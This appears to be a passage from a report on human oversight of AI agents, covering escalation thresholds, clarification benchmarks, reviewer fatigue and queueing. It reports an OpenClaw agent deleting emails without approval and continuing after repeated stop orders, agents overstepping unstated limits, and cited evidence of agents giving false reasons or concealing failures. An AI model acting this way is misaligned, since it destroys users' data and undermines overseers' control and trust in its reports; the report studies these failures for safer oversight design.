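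In the first turn of each test, the model read a case with a hint about how predictable it was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw that prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate. Comparing hints of different strength shows how often a model escalates at each level of accuracy. The level at which it escalates half the time is its implicit threshold.

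Chow's rule gives, for each threshold, the number of reviews that avoiding one error would have to justify for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied error cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None is high enough |

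A threshold over 100% comes from fitting a straight line to the results. It means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were sure to be right. Nobody told the models how bad an error was, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a team that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept the same prompt would get a very different number of questions. Model size doesn't predict how often a model asks, since the larger Qwen model asks more than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model asks less.

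The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate exceeded the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). Averaged by model, the estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate but was also one of the two most cautious models, so frequent escalation doesn't show that a model knows when it is wrong. However, the inference assumes that escalation depends only on accuracy, and several models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased.

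### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer "costs 4× more than escalating", which means a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. They counted how often each model's choice followed that rule.

| What the model had, besides the hint | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
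| The cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone improved its predictions, but it then escalated less. The scores in the rows without a stated cost are partly unfair, because a model can't apply a ratio it hasn't been given. The runs with more reasoning also used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others. Still, it is easy to add a sentence about costs and let the model reason at length, and the combined gains of 17 and 22 percentage points are large.

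Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples, seemed to solve the problem completely. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the number of reviews an error is as bad as, and compare the result with one review. If the hint implies 80% accuracy and an error is as bad as 4 reviews, the expected loss is 0.8 reviews, so the model should act. After training, the model scored 100% in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% in the other. It also scored 100% on the film task, which wasn't in the training data.

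Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the worked steps but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm at most cost ratios. If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, for example, the threshold is 98%, so the model asks whichever figure in that range it uses. If an error is only as bad as 4 reviews, nearly any figure in that range leads the model to act, and it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

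The model had learned the arithmetic but nothing about its own reliability. A team can do the arithmetic in one line of code, without fine-tuning, but it needs to know the model's accuracy on each kind of step, which it can get from records of past actions.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions.

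| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
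| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of the stops (the first and third reasons) were about what the user wanted, which only the user can say. Only 11% were requests for approval. Almost a third of the interruptions corrected Claude Code or supplied context it lacked, which suggests that it may have failed to ask some questions.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the counts. Claude itself also sorted the reasons for stopping. A question rate that doubles on hard tasks could still be too low. If errors rose tenfold over the same range, the agent would be asking fewer questions per mistake.

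The same study's finding that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from different data, a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents on Anthropic's public interface. Claude judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Even at that rate, about a third of 50-call runs would contain at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly.

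### Tests of whether agents notice what they don't know

Benchmarks, unlike usage data, can show which questions an agent should have asked, because their designers remove information on purpose. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database and software tasks, 1,131 facts in all. For example, a pit-stop query might ask for "quick" stops without saying how quick. The agent could question a simulated person, who revealed a fact only if the question addressed it. Each pair in the table gives database tasks first and software tasks second, and a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

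| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Hidden facts it asked about | Questions that hit a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% |

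The collapse in pass rates is partly arithmetic, since an agent that uncovers 61% of hidden facts would uncover all four in a task only about 14% of the time if the chances were independent. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing, so a missed question lowers pass rates more on the benchmark than in ordinary work, where many guesses are right. The reported share of useful questions may also be too low, because sensible questions about anything outside the hidden facts counted as irrelevant.

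In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to follow the task's intent, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking a question.

When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the hidden facts, compared with 61% when it could explore. Questions asked before the work starts therefore catch only the gaps visible in the request. That may explain why agents recovered much more in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which deletes details from the request itself. On tool-use tasks with two details missing, a tool for asking the user raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate from 38.7% to 80.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 40.3% to 77.4%. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. In HiL-Bench the GPT models found the fewest gaps, so a model family's reputation for asking is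 a poor guide to how its next version will behave, or to how it will behave on a different kind of task.

The software around the model also affects how often agents ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's tools and context, across 20,160 runs. When information was missing or ambiguous, agents in one harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The models differed less from each other than the harnesses did.

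Agents were worst at asking about limits on what they were allowed to do. When Huang and colleagues left out a task's restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but followed the unstated restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. The test is harsh because agents couldn't see the restrictions, but they could have asked, and the researchers' estimates imply that they did so in at most about 10% of these runs. An agent that doesn't notice a missing limit won't ask about it, which is another reason to enforce permissions with rules that don't rely on the agent's judgment.

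### Rewarding the right questions

Anthropic says that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions, aiming for a balance between pausing too often and too rarely. As a sign of the training's effect, the company reports that Claude checks in twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This doesn't compare models with and without the training, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

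Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and published the rewards they used. A question that uncovered a hidden fact earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned the share of hidden facts it had uncovered. In a task with four hidden facts, a useful question is therefore worth 0.3 plus 0.25, so a model that maximizes this reward should ask whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. At that threshold, it would ask five or six needless questions for each useful one. A team whose reviewers find each question burdensome would need a larger penalty.

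After training, the model uncovered more hidden facts, wasted fewer questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa, though less. The test had only 30 new tasks in each field. It also used the same simulated person as in training, so part of the gain may come from learning which questions that simulator accepts.

Rewarding a model for deciding to ask doesn't ensure that it asks a good question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their method separately rewards knowing when to ask and asking useful questions. At the end of a conversation, the model gains or loses reward depending on whether the query was ambiguous. The reward for each question is how much the user's reply raises the probability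 that a second, fixed model gives to the right answer, so a vague question that draws an uninformative reply earns nothing.

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) instead trains coding models under a limit on the average number of questions per task. Each question in a message counts separately, so a model can't get around the limit by packing five into one message. Because the limit is an average, the model can ask more questions on unclear tasks and none on clear ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, argues that extra questions can cancel their own benefit by filling the model's context with irrelevant answers.

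### When the instruction to ask disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, told an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to delete but take no action until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she blames compaction, the condensing of a long conversation into a summary. She says her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. Compaction can also make Claude Code lose an instruction.

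News reports agree on the outline, but the only source for the cause is Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings, and told another user that she might have missed one. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the commands in Yue's screenshot targeted older mail outside a list of messages to keep. The screenshot also shows the agent carrying on while Yue ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, which a lost instruction doesn't explain.

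Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with a different model and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when prompted with a message such as "continue", it deleted mail without approval in 30. The summary omitted the approval instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut violations to 13 in 100 sessions.

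The problem extends beyond email. Across several compaction methods and three kinds of conversation, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents never overstepped their limits when the summary kept the restrictions but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them, so shortening the conversation did not itself cause the overstepping.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from this. A small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a separate list, which the software adds to every summary. More than 90% of instructions survived. On test questions with two possible answers, agents then complied 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, barely better than guessing. A failure rate of 4% to 7% is still too high for irreversible deletions, so these need a fixed approval rule.

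Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, where the conversation presumably never grew long enough for compaction. A team that relies on an instruction to ask should test whether the agent still asks after at least one compaction.

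## Giving the reviewer enough context to judge an escalated case

Under selective escalation, a reviewer may lack the context she needs to judge a case. A developer who approves every step of the invoice task has watched the agent read the code, edit it and run the tests before it proposes deleting a branch. If the agent escalates only the deletion, the question may reach her while she is busy with something else, and she may not have seen the earlier steps.

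The reviewer also stops seeing the agent's routine work, so she loses her sense of what is normal. In the earlier example of a selective rule, 32% of escalated actions were harmful, compared with 2% of all actions. If she judged the agent by her own cases, she would think harmful actions were sixteen times as common as they are. Over months, she may lose practice at the work she has to judge.

### What people lose when a machine does the routine work

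Psychologists studied these losses long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She wrote about industrial plants where a machine runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. The operator usually faces an uncommon fault and so needs more skill than average, but his skills have faded from lack of use.

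Bainbridge also noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they form predictions about what the plant will do next, which help them more than raw readings. An operator who has to act at once lacks those predictions. A reviewer with two minutes for an escalated case is in the same position, unless the request includes what she would have learned by following the task.

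Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect with a navigation task in which people received advice from an expert system, then had to manage without it when it failed. Their decisions were slower after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had over the task.

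That suggests involving the reviewer earlier, for instance by having her agree the plan, which Claude Code users already scrutinise more than single commands. But the evidence for partial involvement is limited. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports somewhat mixed results from the few systematic studies of intermediate levels of automation.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

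Colonoscopy provides the most direct recent evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting bowel growths. The study covered only examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

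The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Zhou also points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so any loss of skill may have mainly affected the detection of less serious growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the experienced doctors' odds of finding one could have fallen by as much as 24%.

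Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so skill may dip during use and recover afterwards. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to selective escalation, because a reviewer decides some cases herself while the agent keeps handling the rest. But spotting polyps on a screen is different from judging a database change, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

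The evidence is thin, but a precaution needn't take much time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for the same reason, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A software team could have each reviewer do a task without the agent every week or two. Bainbridge thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they rarely get to practise.

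### Telling the reviewer that the model deferred

When software escalates a case to a person, it can show that the model deferred, and it can also show the model's best guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of message on the task of deciding whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model could sort most of the photographs and deferred on about 1%.

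The researchers recruited 198 people online, and each judged 80 of the deferred photographs, 20 under each combination of messages. They chose the photographs so that the model's guess was right for exactly half of them. The figures in the right-hand column follow from their published averages.

| What participants saw | Accuracy without the model's guess | Accuracy with the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
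| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

Knowing that the model had deferred raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder because they realised the photograph was difficult, but didn't record how long people took.

Seeing the model's guess made people less accurate. They followed it more when they were unsure, as reviewers of escalated cases are likely to be. Without the deferral message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, so showing the guess helps only if the model is right in more than 63% of the cases it defers. This model was right in about 58%. An agent that escalates everything it rates below 80% might do better, so a team should measure how often its agent's guesses on escalated cases are right before showing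 them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or more expert participants.

Software could also decide case by case when to show a prediction. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares a learned rule for this with people's own choices. The two differed significantly in accuracy on an image task, where the rule tended to do better, but not on an email task. The predictions were wrong in about 5% to 6% of trials, so the results are weak evidence about escalated cases, where the agent's guesses are wrong much more often.

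The closest later test of the deferral message gave a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with breathing failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with AI predictions for each cause. The AI showed 125 clinicians every prediction, including wrong ones. For the other 134, it replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

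For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. The deferral message restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than they had without AI. Undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, so misunderstanding the message probably doesn't explain the result. They also saw predictions for the other conditions, whereas Bondi's participants made a single judgment. The patients the clinicians treated alone always came first. Still, the study suggests that marking something as unknown may not be enough to make a reviewer investigate it.

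### One database change, two requests

Suppose the agent, while fixing the invoices, wants to delete a column called `old_total` from the live database. A weak request would be: "The rounding fix is done and all tests pass. To finish tidying up, I just need to remove an unused column. OK to go ahead?" A good request would give the developer the facts, but this one encourages her to say yes, and she can't check any of it without opening the database herself.

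| Item | What the request says |
|---|---|
| Goal | You asked me to fix the rounding error in the invoices, tidy up afterwards and release the fix. You didn't mention the database. |
| Proposed step | Delete the column `old_total` from the live `invoices` table. |
| What it changes | 412,000 invoices lose this value. In 16,480 of them, it differs from the new total. |
| What I'm unsure of | Whether anyone outside this project uses the column. An account called `finance-export` read it nine days ago. |
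| Alternatives | Leave the column, or rename it now and delete it in a month if nothing breaks. |
| How to undo it | Restore last night's backup, which takes 40 minutes and loses today's invoices. The last test restore worked on 2 September. |

The request should end with a question that she can answer or pass on: "Does finance still use `old_total`?"

In the weak request, "unused" could be an honest mistake by an agent that searched only its own project, and the tests would still pass if none of them covered the finance export. If there is a 10% chance that finance needs the column, and rebuilding it would take two eight-hour days, the expected loss from approving the deletion is 96 minutes of work, compared with about two minutes to read the good request.

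The case for showing the reviewer what a step changes is strong, because the automated reviewers in *Shall We Approve?* that judged by text alone couldn't tell dangerous tasks from safe ones. There is some support for including background, such as the goal, from *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023). Researchers cut an AI's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and information about the conditions surrounding a decision helped people judge when to follow its suggestions.

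Having the agent state what it is unsure of fits Bondi's result, and Jabbour's result is a reason to follow that statement with a direct question. There is less support for listing alternatives. Bainbridge includes them among the kinds of advice a computer can give an operator, but warns that people who follow advice react more slowly and get no practice in thinking for themselves. The cost calculation supports including undo instructions, since a tested backup can reduce a loss of days to one of minutes.

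The proposed step is the hardest item to handle because it is the agent's guess, and Bondi's participants did worse when they saw the model's guess. A reviewer has to see an action before approving it, but the software can first show her the goal and the facts and ask what should happen to the column.

### When an explanation persuades

A well-written request can persuade a reviewer to approve a bad action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader, who starts from the agent's view and doesn't move far enough from it. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents can give reasons that didn't drive their actions, or write reports that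 conceal failures.

For a similar reason, Anthropic doesn't show the agent's explanations to auto mode's classifier, but a human reviewer needs some account of the task. Software can provide much of it by quoting the user's instruction, counting the affected rows and looking up the last test restore. The agent then has to write only what it is unsure of and which alternatives it sees. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking agents' summaries against the raw logs, which would show a team how far it can trust the parts the agent writes.

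Training can make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how models are trained and don't report observing it in an agent.

### Stating reasons before approving

One of their remedies is to make the reviewer think before she approves, by having the software ask her at high-stakes moments what assumption her approval rests on, for example, or what evidence would change her mind. They also propose that she record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should reduce anchoring and leaves a record to check later. For the database change, she might write "safe if finance no longer reads the column" and then notice that she doesn't know whether finance still does.

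The proposal draws on research into prompts that force people to think before accepting a suggestion, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test it on people supervising agents, and they concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Bainbridge gives a stronger reason for doubt. Plants had long made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who has to give a reason fifty times a day may type "looks fine" each time, so the question should come up rarely and ask for a specific fact.

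Asking reviewers for a reason could still be worth the time. Suppose stating one takes half a minute for each of the 500 escalated actions in the earlier example, 160 of which are harmful. That adds a little over four hours. If it raises the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 70%, they stop 16 more harmful actions, at about 16 minutes of added review each. A team would need about 350 planted cases with the question and 350 without to detect an improvement of that size reliably. A team that can't run that many can at least read the reasons and check whether they refer to the case.

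## Alarm fatigue and overloaded reviewers

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts when most of them turn out to need no action. It can lead reviewers to stop reading requests, however clear the requests are. It is hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare, because even an accurate filter will then flag mostly harmless ones.

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a person spends five minutes on each flagged action. The table applies the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode's classifier.

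| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.3 of 10 | 8.3 of 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 1.1% | 17% |
| Review time | 72 hours | 4 hours |

A reviewer goes through about 92 alerts for each real problem with the first stage alone, and about 6 with both stages. Halving the two-stage filter's false alarms would raise the share of correct alerts from 17% to 29%, while halving its misses would raise it to only 19%.

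The rate of one harmful action in a thousand is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. About half of the two-stage filter's alerts would be right at a rate of one in 200, but only about 2% would be at one in 10,000. Anthropic also measured the two error rates on different sets of actions, so the 17% is an estimate, and a team should check a sample of its own alerts to see how many were right.

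### How people respond to too many prompts

Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. These are reports of trouble, so they don't show how often unprompted work goes well. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

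Turan simulated a reviewer who leaves approval prompts on but tires as she answers them. She catches every harmful action in her first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until she catches only 20%. When the filter escalated all 125 actions, 57% of the harmful ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the harmful ones got through, the lowest figure for this reviewer. At lower escalation rates, the extra harmful actions the filter missed outnumbered the extra ones the less tired reviewer caught.

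This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about people. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike Anthropic's testers. The simulation does show that a filter can be too cautious even if each extra question seems worth asking, because each question makes later ones less useful.

### Does a higher share of real problems help?

People are more likely to miss things they rarely find. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others in which people searching images for a target made more errors when it appeared in at most 10% of them. Researchers have found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening.

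*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them, even though they had been told the proportion. A majority vote of seven students did worse than a single student. Adding a second or third reviewer helps only if reviewers are right more often than not. If three reviewers are each right 49% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right only 48.5% of the time.

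Selective escalation should help here because it raises the share of real problems among the cases people see. In the example, the two-stage filter raises it from 0.1% to 17%. But 17% may not be high enough. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells were cancerous, and participants still missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells.

Yan's experiment shows that showing reviewers a higher share of real problems doesn't always help them catch more. The automated reviewer in that study allowed 8 of the agent's 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the request. Overreach therefore made up 70% of the actions these participants saw, compared with 39% for participants who reviewed every action. They blocked slightly less of it, though the difference could be due to chance, and spent about 12 seconds on each prompt compared with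 8.

More than 80% of participants in both groups allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Inattention probably doesn't explain these approvals, because the call looks helpful and a person may approve it after careful thought. Filtering helps reviewers who would recognise a problem if they were paying attention, but it does less for those who understand the action and don't object to it.

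*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more of the real problems than blanket oversight when both had a false alarm rate of 1%. According to the paper, the gain may not hold at other rates.

Filtering can also create a new kind of error. Pesenti and colleagues showed 226 people 150 galaxy images each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Participants correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They did worse on the common kind, the opposite of Wolfe's result. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix, though they don't consider the evidence conclusive.

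The two results may differ because the participants had different expectations. Epping's students had been told that cancerous cells were rare and leaned towards "normal", while nobody had told Pesenti's participants the mix. If a reviewer receives nothing but harmful actions for an hour, she may start to doubt herself and approve one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven. That seems sensible, but it won't remove the tendency to miss rare problems, since Epping's students had been told and still showed it.

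### When no alert looks like an all-clear

Besides responding badly to alerts, reviewers can put too much trust in the absence of one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid didn't flag. A team needs to measure the two separately, because it could improve how people handle alerts while making them less watchful the rest of the time.

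The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

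It is usually reasonable for reviewers to trust the absence of an alert. In the example, the two-stage filter leaves 1.7 harmful actions among about 9,950 unflagged ones, or one in 5,900, and nobody should inspect them all. The harm comes when reviewers also stop supervising in other ways, such as watching the agent and interrupting it.

Suppose a filter flags 83% of an agent's harmful actions, and a developer who watches the agent notices half of the rest. If she stops watching, about 0.85 more harmful actions get through for every ten attempted. If having fewer prompts also raises her catch rate on flagged actions from 60% to 70%, she stops 0.83 more, so the change makes almost no difference. With a filter that flags only half of the harmful actions, she would miss 2.5 more and stop 0.5 more. Relying on alerts is therefore much riskier when the filter misses a lot, and the user can't see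 what it misses.

### Why a small rise in questions can cause long waits

A reviewer who needs five minutes per question can handle 12 an hour. If questions arrive at random, at 9 an hour on average, she has spare time, but some still arrive close together and have to wait. In queueing theory, the average time from question to answer is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours, where *μ* is the number of questions she can handle in an hour and *λ* is the average number that arrive in an hour.

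| Questions per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number waiting or in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |

At 12 or more questions an hour, the queue keeps growing. The formula assumes one reviewer, independent questions and review times that vary widely around the average. If every review took exactly five minutes, answers would still take much longer as the queue got busier, about 13 minutes at 9 questions an hour and 33 minutes at 11.

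Because of this steep rise, modest differences between agents matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. If each did 30 tasks an hour and had this reviewer to itself, the first would wait more than four hours for an answer and the second about 19 minutes.

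A shared queue shortens waits without adding staff. If two reviewers each receive 11 questions an hour in separate queues, answers take an hour on average. If they share a single queue of 22 questions an hour, answers take about 31 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. But a question may then reach someone who doesn't know the project.

Agents wait much longer when their questions arrive together. If a login service that 60 agents depend on fails and each agent asks one question, a single reviewer needs five hours to answer them all, and the average agent waits about two and a half hours. If the same questions arrived at random over an eight-hour day, the average wait would be about 13 minutes.

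### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Confirmation requests from Waymo's driverless taxis backed up on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests, and the slow responses added to congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

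The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account from a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city officials.

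Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. An escalation rule can pass every test and still fail in this way, because testing one car, or even a hundred on an ordinary day, doesn't show what happens when all the cars become unsure for the same reason. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, and at the hearing it declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

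Waymo responded mainly by reducing its cars' need to ask for checks. It is giving them information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and it told the hearing that it had set up a triage system for urgent problems. Better information is a good fix if the checks rarely changed what the cars did. If the checks prevented accidents, though, asking for fewer would reduce congestion but cause more collisions. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which is the case.

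### Comparing the remedies

Batching can mean saving up questions for set times or answering related questions together. Saving them up spares the reviewer interruptions but leaves the number of questions unchanged, and an hourly batch adds half an hour to the average wait. Grouping questions by cause can remove most of the work. If 60 agents are stuck on the same login failure, one answer could free all of them. One of the 60 may differ from the rest, so the software should first check that they share the facts the answer depends on. Security teams already do something like this with alerts, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) includes correlating related alerts as one of four stages in its survey of methods.

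Seeded tests, which plant known cases among real ones, can improve vigilance as well as measure it. Epping and colleagues tried this in their second experiment, with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images for prizes. One image in three was a test with immediate feedback. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of the 20% found among the real ones, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. This change raised the share of cancerous images overall only from 20% to 30%.

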